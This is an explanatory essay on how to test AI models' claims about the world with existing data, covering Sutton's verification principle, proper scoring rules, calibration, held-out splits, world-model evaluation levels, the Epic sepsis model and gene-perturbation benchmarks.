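# Verifying an AI model's claims about the world without acting on them

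## What an offline check is, and why some say it is not enough

Artificial intelligence (AI) models make claims about the world, such as that a drug is toxic or that a storm will turn north. An offline check tests such a claim using only existing data, without anyone acting on the claim or waiting for a new outcome. Developers and scientists rely heavily on these checks because trying out a claim in the world can take years or hurt someone. Some researchers doubt that offline checks are enough. The best known is the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argues that a system has to test its knowledge against what happens to it, and that today's language models do not do this.

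One can check the claim "this bridge will carry the 30-tonne truck" by consulting records, such as the design drawings, the inspection reports and a log of earlier crossings. One can also wait for somebody else to drive a similar truck across and watch, or drive the truck itself across.

Testing a claim by its consequences, in the strict sense, means acting on the claim and seeing what follows. Driving across is a test of this kind. It supplies new outcomes, meaning events later than the claim that could show it to be false, and those outcomes result from the tester's own action. Waiting also supplies new outcomes, but without any action by the tester, as when weather forecasters find out each morning how yesterday's forecast did. Records supply no new outcomes, though they consist largely of outcomes that were once new to people who were waiting or acting at the time.

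Acting does not always give the strongest evidence. Suppose the log lists 300 crossings by 30-tonne trucks and no failures. If the crossings were independent and alike, a bridge that fails once in a hundred crossings would get through all 300 without failing only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power 300 is 0.049). A single safe crossing today rules out far less. But the log cannot cover the damage from last winter's flood, which scoured the foundations. Waiting might reveal that damage, but only if heavy trucks still use the bridge. Driving across would reveal it, but could destroy the truck.

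### Where a model's claims come from

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running the program on examples, measuring how far its output is from the correct one, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times.

For a language model, the examples are text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model gives every possible token a probability. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. To write, the program picks a token from its own predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again. Given a question about the bridge, it may continue with "Yes, it will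 hold." That sentence is a claim because it is true or false depending on the world, regardless of how it was produced. Developers usually train the model further, raising the probability of answers that human raters prefer or that software can confirm, such as sums or code. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. Other models make claims in other forms. A weather model outputs wind speeds, and a robot's model may output video frames.

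In the broad sense used here, an AI system's world model is whatever in the system lets it predict how the world is or what will happen, whether engineers built it as a separate part or it is implicit in the weights. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a similar broad sense, any model that predicts or generates future states, with a narrow one, a model that predicts what would follow if an agent took certain actions and how good the result would be. The broad sense may need only P(o | h), the probability of future observations o given the history h. The narrow sense needs P(o | h, do(a)), the probability of those observations if someone intervenes by taking the actions a. "Heavy trucks that come to this bridge get across" is a claim of the first kind. "Our truck would get across if we sent it" is a claim of the second kind, an interventional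 claim, and a log of trucks whose drivers chose the bridge for their own reasons may not settle it. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as "cross if the posted limit exceeds the truck's weight, otherwise take the detour".

A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them. Testers therefore use held-out data, which they keep out of training and use only for the test. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. In its account, researchers can do anything they like with the training set, and they rank models by their scores on the test set.

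How the tester feeds in the data also matters. A model that predicts a truck's speed one second ahead might always come out 1% too high. In an open-loop test, the model predicts from recorded history, so it gets the true speed each second and its error stays at 1%. In a closed-loop test, the model's outputs affect its later inputs. If each prediction becomes the input for the next, the error grows to 64% after 50 seconds. Yu and colleagues note that many world models perform well in open-loop tests but degrade sharply in closed-loop ones. A closed-loop test can still be offline if the loop runs inside a simulator built from old data.

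### Sutton's verification principle

Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he argued that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself.

The reasoning is practical. If a system cannot find its own errors, people must, and the system can then never outgrow what people can monitor and understand. Sutton was criticizing hand-built knowledge bases. People typed in facts such as "birds have wings," and the system had no way to check them. Chess programs such as IBM's Deep Blue could check more, because they searched through the moves ahead to see whether a move led to a good position. But people had tuned the function that scored positions, and Deep Blue never assessed it. The backgammon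 program TD-Gammon did assess and improve its own scoring function, which Sutton counted as a major strength.

In a companion essay written a day earlier, Sutton (2001) asked what a chair is. A robot might have a detector that responds to the sight of chairs, but people would still have to tell it which responses were right. If the robot also has a routine for sitting down and a way to measure whether the sitting succeeded, it can correct the detector without help. A robot that labels something a doorway and then cannot get through it will make the same mistake again unless something in the system registers the failure. The routine is separate from the test, so a robot can have a complete procedure for walking to the lunchroom without any way to tell whether it has arrived.

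In 2025 Sutton applied the same argument to language models. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview published that September, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a program must build a world model to imitate so much human text. Sutton disagreed. He said that language models mimic people, who do have models of the world, and that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He added that they lack ground truth, a fact against which an answer can be corrected, because nothing in their setup defines the right thing to say. Patel pointed out that one can ask a model how a user will reply. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but argued that it would not change if the user then said something else.

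*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) applies the point to training models on human judgement. An expert who rates a cake recipe without baking it is prejudging the result, whereas a person who eats the cake and reports on it supplies a signal from the world. Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, which people got past by running experiments and revising their principles. Without such contact with the world, they write, an AI system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge."

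### Patel's replies

Patel first replied, during the interview, that next-token prediction already does what Sutton was asking for, because the model predicts what comes next and then updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, what it should say, and not what happens in the world in response.

About a week later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel agreed that this training teaches a model what a human was likely to say. But he described imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. He also argued that a model of people gives later training a starting point. Developers have gone on to train language models on problems with checkable answers, achieving gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he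 thinks nobody could have done this from scratch. Whether to call the starting point a world model seemed to him a question of terminology.

Patel is right that the predictions are tested, and the test is an offline check that models can fail. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports an average penalty per token on held-out data of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to more than 45%.

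The test checks a claim about text. Suppose nine documents in ten repeat a myth about bridges and the tenth corrects it. The model that gives the myth a probability of 90% gets the lowest penalty, so on this point the better a model predicts text, the more reliably it repeats a falsehood. But in a table of measured tide heights, the next number is a measurement, and a model that predicts it has got something right about the sea. How much the test shows about the world therefore depends on how accurately the text describes it. OpenAI's test text was a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so the falling penalty is not evidence about trucks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports the general objection from researchers at Google DeepMind that a low score does not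 prove accuracy.

### Who has to be able to verify

The principle of 2001 is about whether a system can verify its own knowledge, not whether anyone else can, so the argument against language models is much weaker as an argument against offline checks. An engineer with the inspection reports can discover that a model is wrong about a bridge, even though a model with fixed weights cannot discover this itself. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton himself said that a language model's knowledge stays correct because people made sure of it during training and then froze the model. He meant this as a criticism, but it implies that outsiders can do the checking. Freezing even helps an outside tester, since the weights in use remain the ones that were tested.

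His worry about scale still holds. Models produce claims faster than people can look them up, and some claims are far harder to check than to make. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test on a general population. If no such study is on file, searching old records cannot replace it.

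Sutton's account does not always require action either. In the interview with Patel, he described knowledge as statements about a stream of experience, some about what an action will lead to and others about which events follow which. A tester checks both kinds against the stream. When events follow one another regardless of what anybody does, the tester can wait, or use a recorded stream and withhold the later part from the model. No action can test a claim about the past, such as "this bridge closed for repairs in 1998", so the tester has to rely on records.

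Comparing predictions with real outcomes does not guarantee a good test either. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019), who worked in the same tradition as Sutton at the University of Alberta, used data from a person operating a robotic arm to train two predictors of the elbow motor's angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. One predictor's output rose before the signal rose and fell before it fell. The other's followed the current signal and anticipated nothing, yet it had the lower error, both moment by moment and over the whole trial.

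### Why a proof needs no outcome

Learning from checkable answers has gone furthest in mathematics. Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. They present this as learning from experience, but the experience is unusual because AlphaProof's feedback came only from a set of rules. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted step. If every line passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, and no later event can change that. Sutton accepts the difference. He told Sequoia Capital that the operators in mathematics are already known, whereas a model of the world has to be learned.

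An empirical claim usually contains some mathematics, which a proof checker can check. If we treat the truck as a single load of 300 kilonewtons at the middle of one 10-metre steel beam, and ignore the beam's own weight, the greatest bending moment is the load times the span divided by four, or 750 kilonewton-metres. Dividing this by the section modulus, which measures how well the beam's shape resists bending, gives the peak stress. With a modulus of 0.005 cubic metres, the stress is 150 megapascals, and ordinary structural steel starts to yield at about 250. A proof checker could confirm every step of this calculation but not the modulus, which comes from a drawing or from someone measuring the beam. If rust has since reduced the modulus to 0.003, the algebra is still correct, but the stress is 250 megapascals and the steel is about to yield.

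## Stating the claim and choosing evidence that fits it

A model's answer to a question about interest rates may be, "Rates will probably ease." No record could show that this answer is wrong. Mortgage rates might fall while credit-card rates rise, rates might fall in Canada but not in the United States, or they might not fall for three years. "Probably" could mean 55% or 95%.

To be testable, the answer must specify a quantity, the population it covers, a date, a source that will settle the matter, and a probability. For example, "There is a 70% chance that the average interest rate on new 30-year fixed-rate home loans in the United States will be at least 0.25 percentage points lower in the last week of June 2027 than in the first week of December 2026, as measured by the weekly survey from the mortgage company Freddie Mac." A tester can specify the first four by asking a precise question,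 but the model has to supply the probability, since otherwise the tester is scoring their own guess about what "probably" meant.

A claim can name its index, threshold and source and still be ambiguous. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used about 8,000 questions built from news events. One asked whether US consumer prices would be up at least 4.0% on the year before "in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March 2026 report". The Bureau normally publishes each month's figure in the following month, so the phrase could mean the report about March or the report published in March. Statistical offices also revise some figures, such as GDP, long after the first release, so a claim about one of these should say which release counts. Turtel and colleagues dropped questions they could not settle unambiguously. This makes the scores more reliable,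 but a model's record on clear questions may not predict how it does on ambiguous ones.

### Five kinds of claim

The claim about home loans concerns a future event. A slight change of wording can produce a claim of another kind, which needs other evidence. In May, a model might make any of these claims about a patient with an untreated tumour:

| Kind of claim | Example | Existing evidence that bears on it |
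|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | "The March scan showed a tumour 3 cm across." | The report on the March scan |
| Unseen but existing observation | "The April scan, which I have not seen, shows 4 cm." | The April scan, which the tester has kept from the model |
| Future event | "The tumour will be larger in June." | The model's record on earlier patients whose outcomes are on file |
| Effect of an action | "If she starts drug A now, the tumour will be smaller in June." | Trials that gave the drug to some patients at random; with more assumptions, ordinary treatment records |
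| What would have happened otherwise | "If she had started drug A in January, the tumour would be smaller now." | The same trials and records, plus assumptions about her particular case |

Existing data can settle the first two claims, as far as the scans can be trusted. For the claim about June, they can only show how often the model has been right about similar patients. This is evidence about the model's reliability, and it applies to this patient only if she resembles them.

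The claim about starting drug A now is harder to verify, because doctors choose who gets a drug, so the patients who took it may differ from those who did not. Somebody could still test that claim by giving the patient the drug. The claim about January can't be tested this way, because she did not take the drug then, and giving it to her in July would test a different claim.

Yu and colleagues distinguish these last two kinds of claim. A claim about the effect of an action is interventional and concerns the range of outcomes that could follow. A claim about what would have happened otherwise also requires working out from the actual outcome what was peculiar to the case, such as unusually fast growth in February, then holding that fixed and changing only the action. A trial in which the drug shrank 60% of tumours gives a probability for the next patient, but it does not show whether the drug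 would have shrunk this patient's tumour.

*From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) describes the Medical World Model, a system that simulates how a tumour might grow or shrink after different treatments. A patient's next scan tests the simulation of the treatment she gets, so the paper's point that nobody can directly observe these simulated futures applies only to the treatments she does not get.

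### Scoring probabilities

A claim that an event is 70% likely can be right even if the event doesn't happen, so testers score many such claims together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose nine of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 90% each time was off by 0.1 nine times and by 0.9 once. The squared errors add up to 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90, for an average of 0.09. A forecaster who said 60% each time was off by 0.4 nine times and by 0.6 once, for a total of 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.80 and an average of 0.18. A lower average is better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that someone with no skill who always says 50% scores 0.25.

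The logarithmic score uses the same penalty as language-model training, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. (Some researchers leave out the minus sign, so that higher is better.) The average penalty is 0.33 for the forecaster who said 90% and 0.55 for the one who said 60%. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster who said 99% each time would have a Brier score of 0.098, hardly worse than the 0.09 for saying 90%, but a logarithmic penalty of 0.47. Saying 100% each time would give a Brier score of 0.10 and an infinite logarithmic penalty.

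Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If the forecaster believes 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating 90%. The expected logarithmic penalty, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest when p equals q.

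*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) calls a scoring rule proper if the perfect forecast gets the best expected score. The rule is strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the tester averaged the gaps between forecast and outcome without squaring them, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a gap of 0.42 from saying 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%.

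Small technical changes can also make a good rule reward dishonest answers. Because the logarithmic penalty can be infinite, developers often cap it for probabilities below some floor. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that with a floor of one in a thousand the rule is no longer proper. Suppose an engineer believes that a bridge has one chance in 10,000 of failing this year. If the bridge fails, the answers "one in 10,000" and "impossible" receive the same penalty, but if it stands, "impossible" receives a slightly smaller one. The engineer therefore does best by denying the risk, so the capped rule is a poor way to score forecasts of rare disasters. The Brier score needs no floor because its penalty is never infinite.

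### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster who gives ten events a 90% chance each is perfectly calibrated if nine of them happen, but these forecasts can't help anyone tell in advance which one won't.

Compare a forecaster who gave 100% to eight events, all of which happened, and 50% to the other two, one of which happened. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score is 0.05. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate the two qualities in 1973, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to analyse AI forecasts. The Brier score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus resolution:

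- Uncertainty depends only on the events. It is the share that happened times the share that did not, here 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- Miscalibration, which Murphy's scheme confusingly labels "reliability", is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and frequencies. For the forecaster who said 60%, it is (0.6 − 0.9)² = 0.09, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.18 and 0.09.
- Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. It is zero for anyone who gives every event the same number. For the forecaster who singled out two doubtful events it is 0.04, which brings the score down from 0.09 to 0.05.

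Brier scores on different sets of questions are not comparable, because uncertainty depends on the events. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites a score of 0.096 on one benchmark for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. That is worse than the 0.09 of someone who gave each of ten events a 90% chance and knew nothing about any particular one, but the superforecasters had harder questions.

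The same thing can happen with real data. Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast, each with a different strictly proper rule as the reward, and tested them on 965 held-out questions. Training with the Brier score or the logarithmic score lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to about 0.165. The calibration error, which is the average gap between probabilities and frequencies after sorting forecasts into ten bins, fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier reward and 0.043 with the logarithmic one.

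The answer was yes for 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions. Someone who answered 27% to every test question without reading it would have had a calibration error of only 0.015, better than every version of the model. But their Brier score would have been 0.204, worse than every version, including the untrained one, which had the worst calibration. A tester who reported only calibration would therefore have rated this person above every version of the model, even though they knew the least about the questions.

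Ten events are also far too few to judge calibration. If each event really had a 75% probability, exactly nine of the ten would happen about 19% of the time, and a forecaster who said 90% for each would look perfectly calibrated. Many published comparisons don't account for this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that in Bean and colleagues' review of language-model benchmarks, only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

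### When a test is weaker than the claim

Developers also make claims about what a whole model is good for, such as "this model can replace test runs on the real robot". A model can score very well on a sound test that has little to do with the claim. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, treats this as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

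In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues showed that a program could detect diabetic eye disease in existing photographs of the retina, and its results closely matched ophthalmologists' judgements of the same images. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) accepts this as evidence that the program can perform that specific task. A claim that the program works well in a clinic needs evidence from clinics, where the cameras, the patients and the staff's response to a warning may differ.

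Yu and colleagues looked for such mismatches in research on world models for robots and other systems that act in physical surroundings. They recorded each paper's claims and measurements. About forty of the works dealt with uses such as planning, comparing policies or training robots. The most common measurements were how closely predicted video matched recorded video and how well a robot performed at the end. Many papers reported only these two. The first is an open-loop test against what happened, so it does not show what other actions would have led to. The second does not separate the world model's contribution from those of the training method, the reward and the rest of the data. Only about a dozen works checked whether the model ranked policies in the same order as real or simulated trials did.

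Almost none measured what happens when a planner searches for actions that the model predicts will have good results. Such a search tends to find the model's mistakes, because actions whose results the model overestimates rank near the top. Yu and colleagues call the difference between the predicted and actual results the exploitability gap.

From this they conclude that papers repeatedly treat weak evidence as support for strong claims. Their counts show that certain tests are missing, but they did not count how many papers overclaim, and they took the figures from their own tables without checking every appendix. They recommend that developers declare the tasks, policies, kind of action, length of time and intended use, which resembles the rewriting of "rates will probably ease". "A good world model for robots" might become "ranks policies for pushing cups across a table, given the commands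 to the gripper, over 40 seconds".

### The ladder from L0 to L7

To match tests to claims, Yu and colleagues arrange the tests on a ladder. For a model that generates video of a robot pushing a cup, the questions would be:

| Level | What it covers | Question |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Visual plausibility | Does the video look real? |
| L1 | Prediction of recorded futures | Does it match what happened next in a recording? |
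| L2 | Fit with the instruction | Does it show a robot pushing the cup, as the user asked? |
| L3 | Physical plausibility | Does the cup stay solid, and fall when it leaves the table? |
| L4 | Response to actions | Does a harder push change the result in the right way? |
| L5 | Outcomes | Does the model get right whether the push succeeded? |
| L6 | Comparing policies | Does it rank policies in the order that trials do? |
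| L7 | Improving a policy | Do the robot's decisions improve when it uses the model? |

The tests up to L3 assess the video itself. L4 is the first level that distinguishes a model that predicts the effects of actions from one that predicts what usually comes next. Yu and colleagues warn that the levels are only roughly ordered. A model that produces no video may do badly at L0 and still help a robot plan at L7.

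They place Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a video-generating world model from the chip maker NVIDIA, at L0 to L4. Its developers had measured video quality, physical common sense, the geometry of several camera views and the prediction of video from a robot's actions. The placement records only what the developers measured, because they credit a paper with a level for any relevant number, however good or bad the result. These tests would not support a claim that Cosmos-Predict can be used to tell which of two robot policies is better. That claim belongs at L6. In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that kind, and the model's results agreed less well with a physics simulator than those of a rival, Ctrl-World.

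The distinction matters because models that make better-looking video may not be more useful. Shang and colleagues combined 16 measures of video quality into one score. Its correlation was 0.825 with human judgements of the videos, 0.600 with the videos' value for training robots, and 0.360 with success in planning a robot's actions. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.) Yu and colleagues cite this benchmark as evidence that looks and usefulness diverge. But Shang and colleagues tested only six models as planners, on two tasks. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.360 runs from about −0.6 to 0.9. The low correlation is a reason not to assume a link, but it is too uncertain to show that there is none.

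Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much closer link in *GigaWorld-1*, where an automatic measure of visual fidelity had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of how well world models reproduced real robot trials. Some of that correlation was built in, because the ratings partly graded appearance. On a scale of 0 to 3, a video with the right outcome got 3 if it looked good and 2 if it did not, and one with the wrong outcome got 1 or 0 on the same basis. Measures of how steady the background and textures stayed had correlations of about −0.4 with the ratings, because a video in which nothing moves scores well on steadiness even though it doesn't reflect any of the robot's actions.

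Chen and Zhu call visual fidelity necessary but insufficient for a world model. "Necessary" is too strong if models that don't generate realistic video can help robots plan, as Yu and colleagues report of Meta's V-JEPA 2. Chen and Zhu also give a tumour shrinking without treatment as an example of an impossible prediction, but doctors have documented rare cases of this, so a test of physical plausibility could count a true prediction as an error.

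Weak tests do the most harm when people want to rely on the model instead of the real world. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) proposes that where real trials are expensive, AI agents should train and be evaluated mostly inside a world model and act in the real world only occasionally. That use calls for evidence at L6 and L7, but *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) notes that most existing tests at those levels run only in simulators.

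Yu and colleagues grant that many systems have a more modest purpose. If the claim is only that a model generates plausible video, tests at L0 to L3 are the right evidence and may be enough. A film studio can use a convincing clip of a cup tipping over even if the real cup would have stayed upright, but an engineer deciding how hard a robot may push the cup needs to know whether it would tip. Yu and colleagues also accept a lower-level score in place of a higher-level one where someone has checked that the two correlate.

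## Keeping data back to test on

A developer has 10,000 recordings of a robot pushing cups and trains a model on 9,000 of them. The model then correctly predicts whether the cup topples in 900 of the other 1,000. The robot's next push is in neither set, so why should 90% accuracy on those recordings be evidence of how well the model will predict that push?

The model's score on the 1,000 held-out recordings indicates how accurate it will be on new cases if two conditions hold. First, the recordings must have had no influence on the model, so that it could not adapt to their quirks. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this independence makes the held-out score a valid estimate of accuracy, with a margin of error that one can calculate. Second, the test cases must come from the same source as the cases the claim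 is about. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning rests on this assumption. If the recorded cups were all empty, the score doesn't estimate how accurate the model will be on a cup full of water.

### Sampling error

Even when both conditions hold, the score depends on which recordings happened to be in the test set. If a model is right with probability p on each of n independent cases, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.0095. In about 95% of such tests, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the result is 90%, plus or minus 1.9 points. Halving that margin requires four times as many cases.

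The cases also have to be independent. If the 1,000 recordings show only 50 cups, pushed 20 times each, and the model is always right about some cups and always wrong about the others, the test effectively has 50 cases and the margin is 8.3 points.

Suppose a second model takes the same test and gets 880 right. Because both models answered the same questions, the tester can ignore those that both got right or both got wrong. If the models differ on 40 questions and the first is right on 30 of them, the margin on its 2-point lead is 1.2 points. Two equally good models would split 40 such questions at least this unevenly only about 0.2% of the time. If the scores had come from separate tests, the margin would be 2.7 points, and the lead could easily be luck. If the models had taken the same test but differed on 180 questions, with the first right on 100, the lead would still be 2 points but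 the margin would be 2.6.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, recommend paired comparisons for machine-learning competitions, where rival models tend to fail on the same cases. They compared the top ten entries in a Kaggle photo-rating contest this way. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader.

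### Which cases to hold back

The way a tester divides the data determines what is new to the model in the test. For a model that predicts illness from hospital records, the main choices are these:

| How the tester splits the records | What is new in the test | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| At random | The individual record | The model works on further records of the same patients |
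| By patient | The patient | It works on new patients at the same hospitals |
| By hospital | The hospital, with its equipment, staff and habits | It works at other hospitals like the ones in the test |
| By date | The period | It keeps working as time passes, at least over the gap in the test |
| By treatment | The treatment | It predicts the effects of treatments absent from its training |

The strictest split is not always the right one. A hospital that will use the model only on its own future patients needs a split by date, and does not need to know how the model would do elsewhere. (For a language model, the date that matters is its training cutoff.)

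Random splits are easy to get wrong because near-duplicates can land in both the training and test sets. A dataset might hold 2,000 scans, five from each of 400 patients, half of whom have a disease in all five scans. If the tester trains on a random 80% of the scans, the chance that a given test scan has none of the same patient's other four scans in training is about 0.2 to the power 4, or 0.16%. A model that had learned to recognise individual patients, but nothing about the disease, would therefore score almost 100% on the test scans and 50% on new patients.

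Milder cases are harder to notice. If 30% of the test scans have a near-duplicate in training, and the model gets 99% of those right but only 75% of the rest, it scores 82% overall. Adding more test scans of the same sort would narrow the margin of error around 82%, but the model's accuracy on new patients would still be 75%.

Duplicates aren't always obvious, either. Two genes with different names can code for very similar proteins, so a gene that is new to a model may closely resemble one in its training data. *VCBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of cells, therefore compares random splits with splits that use a numerical description of each gene's protein.

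### A new hospital: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which also supplies a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Epic built the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

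Plain accuracy is a poor measure here. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, a program that never raises an alarm is right 93% of the time. Testers instead use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

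Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It therefore caught 843, so about one alarm in eight was correct. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time.

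The move to a new hospital may not explain the whole drop from about 0.8 to 0.63, because the Michigan team also tested the model differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

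The timing matters because the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion. When researchers gave it only data from before any treatment or test, it did no better than chance, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

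Isolating the effect of the site requires keeping the definition fixed and changing only the hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did this at four US health systems. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 at one to 0.84 at another, each with a margin of error of about 0.01, so the site matters a great deal. The study covered 227,091 patient encounters, but for a claim about a fifth health system the sample size is four, and the narrow margins at the individual sites don't apply to it.

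Epic's second version did better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but each health system had first tuned it on its own past records, so this was a split by date. The result suggests that a tuned copy works on the same system's later patients. As Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how well an untuned copy would work. They also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so the AUC of 0.82 there applies only to the other 70%.

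### A new intervention: changing a cell's genes

When biologists turn one gene up or down, the activity of many others changes too. Several AI models are designed to predict these changes for experiments that nobody has done. Researchers can test the models offline by keeping the results of some completed experiments out of the training data and comparing the models' predictions with those results.

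Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models this way. They used data from an earlier study that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. They trained the models on all the single genes and 62 randomly chosen pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. They measured error as the distance between predicted and observed activity across the 1,000 most active genes.

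They also tested baselines, which are simple rules that a good model should beat. The additive baseline uses no data on pairs of genes and assumes that two genes act separately. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and turning up gene B triples it, the baseline predicts that doing both will multiply it by six. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

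The additive baseline by design cannot predict interactions, where the effect of two genes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. The data contained 5,035 interactions out of a possible 124,000, so the models could have outperformed the baseline here. However, none of them was better at finding interactions than a rule that always predicts no change from an untreated cell.

A harder split tests models on genes that appear in no training experiment. On three other datasets, none of the models that could attempt this consistently beat predicting the average response in the training data. The only method that consistently did was a simple linear model that also used gene-changing experiments from another dataset. Training on large collections of unaltered cells helped only slightly. This fits the distinction between predicting what usually happens and predicting the effect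 of an action.

A model's score means little until someone has tried hard to match it with a simple method. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suggest that the models had looked good before because some earlier comparisons were too easy. One rival model was never designed for unseen genes, and a linear baseline in another paper seems to have predicted no change for any new gene.

The finding has held up fairly well, though not on every measure. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets, and in *VCBench* the baselines remained competitive on pairs where neither gene had appeared in training. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, reports that the large models do better on some newer measures and describes the question as unsettled.

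### Using the same test set again

Test data stop being independent of the model once test results influence which model the developer reports or what they try next. If 1,000 models each answer 1,000 yes/no questions by flipping coins, their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The best score is typically about 55%, or 3.2 standard deviations above the average, but the model that got it would score about 50% on new questions.

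Testing several models on the same questions is easy to allow for if the models are fixed before the test. With k models and n questions, the probability that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). At 95% confidence with 1,000 questions, this conservative bound gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points for one model and 7.3 for 1,000 models together.

The formula no longer holds when developers use the scores to build the next model. Blum and Hardt describe an attack in which a contestant submits sets of random answers, keeps those that scored above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. About 500 of the 1,000 coin-flippers would be kept. Their average score is only 51.3%, but their majority vote is right on about 71% of these questions. On new questions, it is still right only about half the time.

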